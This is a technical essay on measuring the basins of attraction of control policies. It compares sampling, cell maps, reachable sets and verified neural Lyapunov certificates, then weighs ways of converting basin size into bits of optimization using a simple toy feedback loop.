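A tiny violation can cut off a large part of the basin. Suppose a flaw in the policy makes the toy loop's state rise instead of fall between 0.5 and 0.50001. Runs that start between 0.5 and 1 get stuck at 0.50001, and the basin loses a quarter of its length. An engineer who checks whether V = |x| falls at 100,000 random states between −1 and 1 has a 61 percent chance of missing the flaw, because only one state in 200,000 lies in the faulty strip. A hundred rollouts would reveal it, since about 25 of them would fail.

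A large share of starts can therefore fail even when only a small share of states violate the certificate's conditions, so *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* uses two separate tests. One checks the learned function at sampled states, and the other simulates sampled starts until they succeed or fail.

A verifier can return three results, which the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". An unknown result can mean that the bounds were too loose or that time ran out, so it is not evidence that the policy fails.

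### Three ways to prove the same condition

The toy loop is simple enough to work through each method by hand. For positive x, the function V = |x| changes at the rate x − sat(2x), which equals

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x.

The task is to prove that g is negative for every x from 0.1 to 0.9. Its largest value there is −0.1, at both ends.

Chang and colleagues used a type of constraint solver called a satisfiability solver to find counterexamples or rule them out. The engineer enters the opposite of the desired condition, which here is that some x between 0.1 and 0.9 has g(x) ≥ 0. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works in dReal, a solver that can handle functions such as sine and tanh. dReal uses interval arithmetic to bound the expression over a box, and halves the box if the bound is inconclusive. Over the whole range,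 ReLU(2x − 1) is at most 0.8 and x is at least 0.1, so the upper bound on g is 0.7, which doesn't rule out a violation. Four halvings produce five boxes, and the upper bound is negative on each. If a box shrinks below a set tolerance without a clear result, dReal returns it as a possible violation, so it can raise false alarms.

A mixed-integer program combines ordinary variables with variables that can only be 0 or 1. It finds the largest value of g exactly. Write y = 2x − 1 for the input of the ReLU unit, which lies between −0.8 and 0.8, and z for its output. The constraints

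y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.8a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.8(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1,

force z to equal ReLU(y). With a = 0 the unit is off and g = −x, which is at most −0.1. With a = 1 the unit is on and g = x − 1, which is also at most −0.1. Both cases are negative, so the condition holds. Every unit whose input can have either sign needs its own 0-or-1 variable, and k of them have 2^k combinations, although solvers can usually discard most of these without trying them. The encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear networks. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle nonlinear physics by putting linear upper and lower bounds on the equations of motion in each cell.

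The remaining method, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses, carries linear bounds through the whole expression. The line x − 0.1 lies on or above ReLU(2x − 1) everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so g is at most (x − 0.1) − x = −0.1, which proves the condition with a single box. This bound is exact because the line touches the ReLU curve at both ends of the range, where g is largest. When the bounds are too loose, the program splits the box and bounds each part again, a procedure called branch and bound.

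Li and colleagues argue that this method scales much better than the other two because a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. They make this claim in the tool's own tutorial, but their reason is plausible because each box can be bounded independently.

### Why proofs fail near the target

V does not change at the target, so any box that contains the target, however small, has an upper bound of at least zero. Boxes near the target are also hard to verify. If interval arithmetic bounds the two terms of x − sat(2x) separately, a box from r to b near zero has the upper bound b − 2r, which is negative only if the box is narrower than its distance from the target. The boxes therefore have to keep shrinking as they approach zero, and no finite number of them reaches it. Rounding errors add to the difficulty because V and its rate of change are both tiny there.

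The simplest response is to leave a small ball around the target unverified, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. Under further conditions, this can show that the state ends up near the target, but not that it converges there.

A separate local proof can cover the gap near the target. Hu and colleagues take a quadratic function from the linearized loop. At distance r from the target, the linear part makes this function fall at a rate of at least qr², for some positive number q, while the curvature can raise it at a rate of at most Kr³. The function therefore falls at every distance between zero and q/K. In the toy loop, dx/dt is exactly −x up to x = 1/2, so the curvature near zero is zero.

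The local proof and the solver's proof must also overlap. A run that enters the unverified ball might leave it again, so the whole ball must fit inside a sublevel set on which the quadratic function falls. Hu and colleagues checked this for two systems with three state variables each, after scaling each variable to the range −1 to 1. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, they left out a ball of radius 0.1, and the local proof would have worked for a radius of up to 0.83. For an electromagnet that holds up an iron ball, the radius was 0.04 and the limit was 0.062. However, they estimated K by sampling the curvature inside the unverified ball, so the local step is not strictly a proof.

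Bechihi and Kapnopoulos calculate the Lyapunov network's contribution to this bound from its weights, without sampling (*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, 2025).

### Verified regions for small systems

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos verified regions for two systems with two state variables, an oscillator run backwards in time and a system with fourth-power terms. They evaluated the learned function on a 50 by 50 grid and kept the points in its estimated region. They drew a square around each of these points and ran the solver dReal on every square. Whenever the solver found a possible violation, they removed that point and all points with a higher value of V. The violations they found lay on the border of the region. In their plot for the oscillator, the learned region comes close to the true basin and is larger than the regions from two quadratic functions.

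The union of the verified squares is not itself a certified region. Only a sublevel set that fits inside it has the guarantee.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions for two systems, a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. They compared six forms of the function, with five training runs of up to 15 minutes for each form on each system. Mixed-integer verification certified the initial test region, except for a small ball around the target, in 59 of the 60 runs.

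Noise changes what a certificate can prove. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, require V to fall on average. If it does so throughout a sublevel set with level c, except at the target, a run from s converges with probability at least

1 − V(s)/c.

This bound can be far below the true probability. If the toy loop has noise of strength 0.3x, which vanishes at the target, the average rate of change of x² is negative up to |x| = 0.957, so c is 0.916. For a start at 0.5, the bound is 73 percent, but the true probability is about 99.996 percent.

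Su and colleagues tested the method on a noisy version of the same backward oscillator. Their neural function failed the condition near the target, so they used a quadratic function there and multiplied the two probability bounds. The neural function gave a larger verified region than a quadratic or polynomial function did. They also simulated 10,000 runs from a point outside the noise-free basin, and more than 10 percent converged. A noisy basin can therefore extend beyond the noise-free one, but only in the weaker sense that recovery has a positive probability.

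None of these four studies began with a finished reinforcement-learning policy. Their systems either had no controller or had one that the researchers trained together with the certificate. Joint training lets the controller adapt to what the verifier can prove, so an existing policy is probably harder to certify. According to the path-following study, the limit for exactly verifying neural Lyapunov functions is six to twelve state variables.

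### Measuring the shortfall

To find out how much of the basin a certificate misses, draw random starts from the test region, run the closed loop from each one, and evaluate V at the same starts. Then report three shares:

- **Certified:** V is at or below the verified level.
- **Recovering but uncertified:** the run succeeds, but V is above that level.
- **Failing:** the run does not recover.

In the earlier toy loop, if V = x² is verified only between −1/2 and 1/2, then 25 percent of the test region from −2 to 2 is certified, another 25 percent is in the basin but uncertified, and the remaining 50 percent is outside the basin. The certificate's coverage, the certified fraction of the basin, is therefore one half. If a certified start fails to converge in simulation, the proof, the simulation or the model contains an error, and the engineer should find it before using these numbers.

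*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* reports enough data to make this comparison for larger systems. Its hand-derived controllers steer a simplified vehicle with four state variables along a circle or a wave, and a quadrotor with six state variables around a vertical circle. A run counts as a failure if it leaves the test box or gets too close to zero speed or zero thrust, where the control formula breaks down.

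The estimated region has two layers. The researchers verified the inner layer, a sublevel set of a known quadratic function, with interval bounds and branch and bound. They tested the outer layer, a sublevel set of a learned function V, only on sampled states. A sampled state passed if V was lower after 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of rescaled time and the run had stayed within the permitted states.

Together, the two layers cover 72.0, 83.4 and 19.1 percent of the simulated basins, averaged over four training runs. The verified layer alone covers 6.4, 1.1 and 0.0 percent. Multiplying these figures by the basin's share of each test box gives the following breakdown:

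| Share of the test box | Circle | Wave | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| In the estimate, tested on samples | 55.7% | 78.2% | 10.7% |
| Recovering, outside the estimate | 23.7% | 15.8% | 45.5% |
| Failing | 15.2% | 5.0% | 43.8% |

The verified layer for the quadrotor is negligible, although its proof took an hour and 21 million boxes. The quadratic function depends on thrust only through acceleration, so it can be small even at zero thrust, where the controller breaks down. The function's level has to stay very low to exclude such states.

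Almost all of the outer layer lies inside the basin. The researchers merged the four estimates for each case and simulated a million new random starts per case. In each case, one start inside the merged region failed, and finer simulations confirmed all three failures. The failing part of each merged region therefore fills at most 17 millionths of the test box, with 99.9999 percent confidence. Even so, the failures show that the merged regions are not inner estimates.

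It also helps to know whether a shortfall comes from the function's shape or its level. On the quadrotor, the sampled violations limited the level to between 0.12 and 0.25, on a scale where the edge of the basin is 1. At those levels, even the exact function that the network was trained to approximate would cover only 46.8 percent of the basin, so the low level accounts for 53 percentage points of the shortfall. The network's errors in shape account for another 28. The two causes are linked, because errors at a few states can force the level down for the whole region.

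### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what they establish and by the largest problems described so far.

| Method | What it establishes | Direction of error | Cost in reported cases | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | The basin's share, within a random error | Either way, and too small if the horizon is short | 10 seconds for 10,000 starts in a simple model | 83, with no fixed limit |
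| Cell map | Every state in the listed cells reaches one attractor, if the Lipschitz constant is right | Too small | 1 to 2 billion simulation steps for four variables | 4, or up to 96 with compression but no proof |
| Reachable sets | Every state in a box enters a set already known to converge | Too small | 100 minutes for a whole region in two variables | 2 for a whole region, 12 for a single box |
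| Certificate tested on samples | The condition holds at nearly all states in the region | Usually too small, but can include failing starts | About an hour to several hours | 6 |
| Verified certificate | Every state in the region converges | Too small, often by a large factor | Training, plus minutes to an hour for the proof | 2 or 3 in most cases here, 12 at most |

The proofs in the table apply only to the model's equations, and trials from random starting states also measure only the simulator's behavior unless someone runs them on the real machine.

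Random starts are almost always the best way to estimate the basin's size. In up to about four dimensions, a cell map is a good addition because it can also prove that some starts fail, which puts an upper bound on the basin's size. A certificate can't provide this bound, since a start outside the certified region may still recover.

Certificates are more useful than estimated recovery rates when the outcome of a particular start matters. A machine can evaluate V at its current state within microseconds and switch to a backup controller if the value is above the verified level. An estimate that 90 percent of starts recover does not help with that decision, because it does not show whether the current state is one of them.

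### Why a larger certified region may not mean a better policy

The share of the test region that a certificate covers is the basin's share of that region multiplied by the fraction of the basin the certificate covers. Suppose policy A's basin fills 60 percent of the test region and its certificate covers 30 percent of that basin, while policy B's basin fills 40 percent and its certificate covers 70 percent of it. The certified shares are then 18 percent for A and 28 percent for B, so B looks better, even though A recovers from 50 percent more starting states.

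Experiments with fixed controllers show how large this effect can be. For the vehicle on the circle in the path-following study, every method was tested on the same controller, and therefore the same basin. A quadratic function covered 8.3 percent of the basin, two other neural methods covered 6.4 and 11.3 percent on average, and the learned function described above covered 72.0 percent.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarged their certified regions without retraining by verifying one square ring after another around the original region until a proof failed. Checking a larger region can permit a higher level of V, because the level has to stay below V's lowest value outside the checked region. The table gives the average certified areas for two of their six forms of V, a quadratic function and a neural network whose design keeps its value between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from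 the target.

| System | Form of V | Area before expansion | Area after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Bounded network | 132 | 821 |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 |
| Path tracking | Bounded network | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The certified area for the pendulum grew about sixfold with the bounded network, although neither the controller nor the function had changed. On path tracking, the expansion reversed the ranking. Ledesma Martin and Pauli did not measure the true basins, and they trained separate controllers jointly with each form of V, so the areas cannot show which controllers recover from more starts. The pendulum's motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity, which suggests that the true basins could be larger than any of these regions.

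In one case, a certified region can still show that policy B has a larger basin than policy A. Random starts in the test region give an upper confidence limit on the share of that region in A's basin. If B's certified share of the same region is larger than that limit, B's basin is almost certainly larger, however much of it the certificate misses.

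## Converting basin size into bits of optimization

A basin is measured as a volume or as a share of a test region, and Flint's essay gives no formula for converting either into a degree of optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization in bits, but its formula does not include the basin. Combining the two ideas requires choosing a target size, a comparison set and a rule for failed starts. Depending on these choices, the same toy loop can score from −4 to 22 bits.

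### The candidate formulas

Write R for the test region, B for the part of the basin inside it, A for the target set, and |B| for the size of B. The simplest candidate is the basin share,

p = |B| / |R|.

When starting states are drawn uniformly, this quantity is basin stability, which is 0.5 for the toy loop. It does not depend on the target's size, although Flint's definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin.

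The size ratio includes the target:

log₂(|B| / |A|).

This formula combines the two sets from Flint with the logarithm from Yudkowsky, but neither of them proposes it. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), which applies Flint's ideas to a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, comes close. It treats a larger set of starting conditions and a smaller target as two ways for a system to optimize more, but it does not quantify either size because none of the possible definitions seemed clearly right.

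The size ratio agrees with a published measure in a special case. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe control as confining a system to a small set of states from a wide range of starts. They measure this by the fall in entropy, H(start) − H(end), where H = −Σ P log₂ P is the uncertainty about the state in bits. For continuous states, they first divide the state space into cells of a chosen width. The toy loop's basin is 2 units wide, so it holds 100 cells of width 0.02. If the loop is equally likely to start anywhere in the basin, its starting entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Once every run has ended in the cell around zero, the entropy is 0. The fall of 6.64 bits equals the size ratio in bits for a target 0.02 wide.

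Yudkowsky's measure starts from a ranking of outcomes by preference. For an outcome x, it is

−log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P₀ is the probability without optimization. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the best one is worth 3 bits and the second best is worth 2, because two of the eight are at least as good. Each further bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance.

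A logarithm makes differences between tiny probabilities easy to see. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) gives the example of a component that raises an AI system's probability of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. This improvement is invisible on a plot of success rates, but it is a gain of 90 bits. The disadvantage is that differences between probabilities near 1 look small. A policy that recovers from 99.99 percent of starts fails a hundred times less often than one that recovers from 99 percent, but its size ratio is only 0.014 bits higher.

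### Robustness and improbability

To decide whether a system is optimizing, Flint looks mainly at whether it still reaches its target when disturbed. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's approach of looking at how improbable the final state is. A system can do well on one test and badly on the other.

Suppose a machine records the pushes that take the toy loop from 0.5 to within 0.01 of zero in 5 time units, then replays them without observing the state. From 0.5, the replay ends where the feedback policy does, so Yudkowsky's measure gives both outcomes the same score. But without feedback, an error in the starting state grows 148-fold in 5 time units. The replay therefore reaches the target only from an interval 0.00013 wide, while the feedback policy has a basin 2 units wide.

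The reverse happens in a system that settles by itself. If the state obeyed dx/dt = −x without any control, every trajectory starting in the test region would be within 0.01 of zero after 5.3 time units. Flint would count this as an optimizing system, like his example of a ball in a valley. But if the default is the system's own behaviour, reaching the target is certain, so it counts as 0 bits of optimization.

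Yudkowsky's essay discusses disturbances only to explain when it is useful to describe something as an optimizer. He argues that it is useful when we can disturb a system enough that we can't predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. His formula doesn't use this condition, only the final outcome, the ranking and the default probabilities.

### How the tolerance dominates the size ratio

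With a tolerance of 0.01, the toy loop's target is 0.02 wide and the size ratio is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. With a tolerance of 0.001, the ratio rises to log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, although the policy and its basin are unchanged. Halving the motor's strength halves the basin but lowers the ratio by only one bit, less than a third of the change from tightening the tolerance tenfold.

The effect grows with the number of state variables. For n independent copies of the toy loop, the basin is a cube with sides of length 2 and the target is a cube with sides of length 2ε, where ε is the tolerance. The size ratio is then

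n log₂(1/ε),

and a tenfold tighter tolerance adds 3.32n bits. This comes to 13.3 bits for the four variables of a cart and pole, and 39.9 bits for the 12 variables of a quadcopter.

Differences between real policies can be much smaller than that. In Xu and Tran's detailed cart-pole model, the better policy recovered from 2.8 times as many starts as the other. The starts were sampled unevenly, so the true basin volumes may not have the same ratio. If they do, the difference is 1.5 bits. In four dimensions, making the tolerance 1.3 times tighter adds the same amount.

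Using the attractor itself as the target fails when the loop converges to a single point, because the attractor then has no volume and the size ratio is infinite. Even when the tolerance comes from the task, most of the score can reflect how demanding the task is rather than how much of the state space the policy recovers from.

### Sampling error in bits

In terms of the basin share, the size ratio is log₂ p + log₂(|R|/|A|). Only the first term comes from rollouts, so with N independent uniform starts the standard error of the score is approximately

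√((1 − p)/(pN)) / ln 2 bits.

If 510 of 1,000 starts recover in the toy loop, the estimated score at a tolerance of 0.01 is 6.67 bits, with a standard error of 0.045. Converting both ends of the 95 percent interval for p to bits gives a range of 6.58 to 6.76. Tightening the tolerance tenfold changes the score by about 20 times the width of this range.

Small samples and short horizons also have little effect on the score. For a small basin, the 10 percent error that remains after a hundred recoveries is only 0.14 bits. The earlier toy test with a horizon of 5 missed a sixth of the basin, which lowers the score by 0.27 bits. If no run recovers, however, the estimated score is minus infinity, and the 3/N rule gives only an upper limit on the score.

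### Why the default must be stated

The size ratio compares the target with the basin. Yudkowsky's measure compares it with what would happen without optimization, so someone has to specify what that means. For the toy loop, one natural choice is to switch the motor off. The state then grows as x(0)e^t, and only starts within εe^(−t) of zero are still inside the tolerance at time t. If the starts are uniform between −2 and 2, the probability of this is εe^(−t)/2, so reaching the tolerance is worth

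log₂(2/ε) + 1.44t bits.

At ε = 0.01 this is 14.9 bits at time 5 and 22.1 bits at time 10. Unlike the basin share and the size ratio, the motor-off default accounts for how unlikely the state is to be near zero without control. An unstable system drives its state away from zero, so the state is much less likely to be near zero at a late time than at an early one.

The growth of 1.44 bits per time unit has a counterpart in control theory. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes data-rate theorems, which give the minimum capacity a communication channel between sensor and controller needs for the controller to stabilize an unstable linear system. This minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. With the motor off, the toy state is multiplied by e in each time unit, so the minimum is log₂ e = 1.44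 bits per time unit.

Touchette and Lloyd prove that a controller with sensors can reduce entropy by more than the best controller without them, but the extra reduction can't exceed the information it gathers about the state. In the toy loop, a push chosen without looking at the state moves all states by the same amount, so their spread still grows by a factor of e per time unit. To stop this growth, the controller must gather at least 1.44 bits per time unit. The growing part of the score therefore reflects the system's instability, and any policy that holds the state near zero gets it.

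Other defaults are also reasonable. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests measuring against a reference agent, which may be one that does nothing. The table gives the bits of optimization for reaching a tolerance of 0.01 in the toy loop under four defaults.

| Default | Time 5 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A state drawn uniformly from the test region | 7.6 bits | 7.6 bits |
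| Motor off | 14.9 bits | 22.1 bits |
| Policy with gain 1, which holds small deviations still | 7.6 bits | 7.6 bits |
| Policy with gain 10 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |

With the gain-10 policy as the default, almost half of all starts reach the target, so reaching it counts for only about one bit. A published score therefore needs to come with the default's dynamics, its start distribution and the time at which the experimenter judges the outcome. Without these, readers can't tell whether a score of 22 bits reflects a good policy or a default that was very unlikely to succeed.

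The choice of default has drawn criticism from the start. An early comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that the number seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. The toy loop supports this objection when the default is a uniform draw from the test region. Widening the region from 4 to 20 units raises the score from 7.6 to 10.0 bits without any change in the policy. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) assumes that a default distribution is given, and a commenter replies that finding the right one is essentially the whole problem. A useful default has to reflect how hard the goal is in a particular environment, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Finding such a default is easier in control than in most fields, because an engineer can switch the motor off in simulation and measure what happens.

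### What happens to failed starts

Yudkowsky's measure rates one outcome at a time, so a successful run of the toy loop scores 22.1 bits at time 10 whether the basin fills half of the test region or a millionth of it. Basin size affects the score only when failed runs count as well.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel extend the measure from an outcome to an action by averaging the scores of the outcomes that the action may produce. The same average works for a policy. At time 10, with the motor-off default and all states within 0.01 of zero ranked equally, half of the toy loop's starts earn 22.1 bits each. The failed ones do not score zero. A start at 1.5 ends about 11,000 units from zero, but only a quarter of uncontrolled runs end that close, so it earns 2 bits. Failed runs earn 2.4 bits on average, and the average over all starts is 12.3 bits. (Leaving the motor off also earns 1.44 bits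 on average, because some uncontrolled runs do better than others by luck.)

An experimenter can treat failures more simply by leaving them out, giving them zero bits, or taking the logarithm of the policy's success rate divided by the default's. The last rule gives exactly the size ratio in bits if the default is a uniform draw from the test region, here log₂(0.5/0.005) = 6.64.

| Treatment of failed starts | Normal motor | Motor half as strong |
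|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22.1 bits | 22.1 bits |
| Logarithm of the ratio of success rates | 21.1 bits | 20.1 bits |
| Average, with each failure keeping its own score | 12.3 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Average, with zero for each failure | 11.0 bits | 5.5 bits |

All four rows use the motor-off default at time 10. Halving the basin lowers the result by zero, one or more than five bits, depending on the rule. The averages are very sensitive to basin size because they multiply the score of a success by the basin share, which also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 starts, the average with zeros has a standard error of 0.35 bits, compared with about 0.05 for the logarithm of the ratio.

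Failures affect entropy in yet another way. If the starts cover the whole test region, the failed half of the toy loop's runs spread over tens of thousands of units by time 10. With cells 0.02 wide, the entropy rises from 7.6 to 11.5 bits, so Touchette and Lloyd's measure gives −3.9 bits for a policy that rescues half of all starts. If the simulation stops each failed run when it reaches 2 or −2, the failures all land in two cells and the score becomes 6.1 bits. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the runs end up. A policy that drives every start into one trap away from the goal scores as well as one that drives every start to the goal.

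### Altair's relative and counterfactual optimization

A run that starts close to the target has little left to do, but Yudkowsky's measure gives it the same credit as one that starts far away. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) separates these cases. Altair calls Yudkowsky's quantity the absolute optimization of a state, Ω(x), and defines the relative optimization of a run as the change between its start and its end:

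Ω(end) − Ω(start).

A run that does not change its rank scores zero, and one that moves down the ranking has a negative score. The two terms can use different probability distributions, but the simplest version uses the same one for both.

For the toy loop, we use the uniform distribution over the test region and rank states by distance from zero, with all states within 0.01 tied for best. A run from 0.5 to the target gives log₂(0.5/0.01) = 5.6 bits, and a run from 0.02 gives one bit. A run that starts at 1.5 and leaves the test region gives −0.4 bits. The policy's average over all starts is 2.4 bits.

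Some systems move up a ranking by themselves, so Altair's second draft, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), also defines counterfactual optimization as a run's relative optimization minus the average relative optimization over a set of starts after the same length of time. If the set is the whole test region with the policy running, the start at 0.5 gets 5.6 − 2.4, or about 3.3 bits using the unrounded values, and the start at 1.5 gets −2.8 bits.

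With this comparison set, the measure can identify unusually successful runs but can't score the policy as a whole. The scores always average zero over all starts, because the calculation subtracts the average over those same starts. A larger basin raises the subtracted average, so each successful run scores lower.

Comparing the policy with the same loop with the motor off avoids this problem. Altair's framework allows this because a state can describe the whole system, including whether the controller is on. Without control, almost every start leaves the test region, and the average relative optimization is −1.4 bits, so the policy's average advantage is 3.8 bits. The starting scores are the same in both averages and cancel, so this advantage equals the policy's average final score, half of 7.6 bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* makes the general point that ranking agents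 by expected counterfactual optimization amounts to ranking them by the expected value they achieve at a chosen time.

Altair also proposes reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the total number of bits. Power in Altair's sense measures speed. Near zero, with no tolerance, the toy loop produces 1.4 bits per time unit at gain 2 and 13 at gain 10, although both gains give the same basin.

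The draft treats robustness as a separate quantity. Altair suggests drawing the start from a probability distribution that reflects our uncertainty about it, then examining the distribution of the resulting scores. The basin share is the simplest summary of those scores, because it counts only how many starts still reach the target. *Optimization*, a terminology page from Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, likewise lists bits, power and robustness as different measures of strength. On this view, basin size is a measure of robustness and doesn't need to be converted into bits. The group's page *Defining optimization* counts systems with attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and adds that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

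### Degrees of success

These measures all rank outcomes but don't quantify how much better one is than another. The basin share counts both a pole that settles just outside the tolerance and a pole on the floor as failures. Ranking states by distance distinguishes the two, but a ranking alone is not enough to compare policies with uncertain results. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes one agent that reaches either the best or the third-best state, and another that reaches either the second- or the fourth-best. Without numerical values for the states, we can't tell which agent does better on average.

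Averaging bits assigns a value to each outcome, but these values come from the default distribution and may have little to do with what the designer wants. The toy loop averages 12.3 bits at time 10, and so would a policy whose runs all ended 9 units from zero, far outside the test region. Most engineers would prefer the toy loop's policy, which fully recovers from half of all starts.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel look for a measure that uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so changing the scale should not change the measure. They note that one earlier proposal, from John Wentworth, does depend on the scale. It converts utilities into probabilities so that each extra unit of expected utility becomes one bit, so doubling the scale doubles the number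 of bits.

They also try a formula that measures every utility u from that of the worst outcome, u_min:

−log₂ [Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over outcomes at least as good as x / Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all outcomes].

This measure does not depend on the scale of the utilities, but it can give strange results. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 9 and 10. Achieving the best one counts as log₂(19/10) = 0.93 bits. If the middle outcome instead has utility 1, achieving the best one counts as only log₂(11/10) = 0.14 bits, even though it is now much better than either alternative.

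MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula for a different reason: adding a terrible outcome with zero probability changes the score. They say this can make the score arbitrarily low, but in the example it raises both scores towards log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the value Yudkowsky's measure gives from the ranking alone. Their post ends without a measure that meets all their requirements.

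## When basin sizes can be compared

The size ratio in bits depends on two volumes, and both depend on how the engineer describes the state. The toy loop's basin runs from −1 to 1 and fills 50 percent of the test region from −2 to 2. Suppose the engineer records y = x³ instead of x, without changing the machine or its trajectories. The basin still runs from −1 to 1, but the test region now runs from −8 to 8, so the basin's share falls to 12.5 percent. The size ratio rises from 6.64 to 19.9 bits, because a target within 0.01 of zero in x is within 0.000001 of zero in y.

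Two sensible ways of measuring a pole's lean can give different basin sizes. Suppose a policy catches a pole released at rest from up to 30 degrees off vertical, and the test region extends to 60 degrees. The policy recovers from 50 percent of starts if the starting angles are distributed uniformly, but from 27 percent if the starting heights of the pole's tip are.

*Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) reviews more than twenty measures of how well a system withstands disturbances. It notes that basin volume and basin stability both depend on the coordinates, and that the test region and the density of starts must be converted when the coordinates change. In the toy loop, a uniform density over x becomes a density of 1/(12|y|^(2/3)) over y, which puts more starts near zero. With that density, the basin's share is 50 percent again. The share is therefore well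 defined once the distribution describes physical starts, such as the pushes a machine is likely to meet, rather than just being uniform in whatever variables the simulator uses.

Researchers still have to choose the distribution. Krakovská and colleagues prove that any attractor scores 100 percent on a small enough region around it, as the toy loop does on the region from −1 to 1, so a high share means little unless the reader knows the region.

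### Variables that reset themselves

A comment on Flint's essay raises a related objection. Anyone can add dummy variables to a system's description and have the dynamics set them to zero at every step. The basin then grows with each added variable, while the target stays small.

Suppose the toy loop has a second variable, z, which can start anywhere between −1 and 1 and which the simulator resets to zero. The basin is then a square with sides of 2. If the target requires both variables to be within 0.01 of zero, the target is a square with sides of 0.02. The basin's area is 10,000 times the target's, which gives 13.29 bits. The original loop scored 6.64 bits, so adding z has doubled the score, although the policy has no effect on z. If z could start anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, it would add 16.6 bits.

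Something similar can happen by accident. The current in a motor may settle within milliseconds, whatever its initial value. A team that includes the current in the state and requires it to end near its resting value gets a higher score than a team that leaves it out.

The commenter suggests choosing the simplest description of the system, but concedes that observers might disagree about which is simplest. Two other fixes are more practical for a control policy. One is to leave z out of the success condition. The target is then 0.02 wide in x and 2 wide in z, so the basin is again 100 times larger than the target and the score returns to 6.64 bits. The other is to use the motor-off default from the bit formulas. The simulator resets z whether the motor is on or off, so z adds nothing to the score.

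The basin share does not have this problem, because the loop recovers equally well from every value of z. It also allows a fair comparison between two policies with different amounts of memory. Their full state spaces differ, but both can run from the same physical starting states, each with its memory set to its published reset value.

### Balls and bottles

A ball in a valley can have a very large basin, but few people would call it an impressive optimizer. Capping a bottle raises the same worry, because the cap greatly reduces the number of places the water can end up. The size ratio correctly gives an ordinary bottle a score of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, since its basin and target are the same set on Flint's description.

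Another reply to his essay describes a harder case, a bottle in a sealed room with a cap that lets water molecules in but never out. The cap would need a power supply, since it would otherwise break the second law of thermodynamics. Every molecule eventually enters the bottle. If the room is 30,000 times larger than the bottle, each molecule contributes about 15 bits. A gram of water contains more than 10²² molecules, so it contributes more than 10²³ bits, far more than any trained policy scores.

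The Dovetail group accepts this kind of result. It counts attractors as optimizers, though dull ones, and its page *Defining optimization* places the more interesting cases among what it calls agents. Altair explains in *About this wiki* that he originally wrote all of the group's pages and that their statements about optimization are opinion. Still, the group's position seems right for control. A basin is a fact about how a system moves, and its size doesn't show how sophisticated the mechanism is. The toy policy's two-unit network, for example, already has the largest basin its motor allows.

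Other tests can distinguish the ball from the robot. Flint's essay describes one called retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to the system would send it to a different target. The toy policy passes this test because, in its biased copy, adding a small constant to the command moved the resting point without changing the basin. The ball fails because someone would have to reshape the valley to redirect it.

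Altair's *Draft* on an optimization toolbox suggests another test, locating the optimizer by changing parts of the system and rerunning it to see which changes destroy the optimization. For a trained policy, the change can simply be switching it off. With the motor off, the toy loop stays at the target only if it starts exactly there, so the policy and its motor account for the whole basin.

### One basin covers one environment

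The reviewer who called the clause about disturbances in Flint's essay redundant also has a deeper objection, which is that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If learning is left out, pandemics and runaway global warming also count as optimization, although they require very different remedies than dangerous AI does.

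The basin of one closed loop cannot show this ability because it describes a policy in only one environment. If half of all machines have their motors wired backwards, the toy loop on those machines becomes dx/dt = x + sat(2x), and no start except zero recovers. The toy policy then recovers from an average of 25 percent of starts across both kinds of machine.

A policy with memory can do better. It could push at full strength for 0.05 time units as if the wiring were normal, observe which way the state moves, and then push in the correct direction. On a machine wired backwards, the trial push drives the state away from zero, so only starts within 0.90 of zero recover. The share of starts that recover is 45 percent on those machines and 50 percent on the others, for an average of 48 percent.

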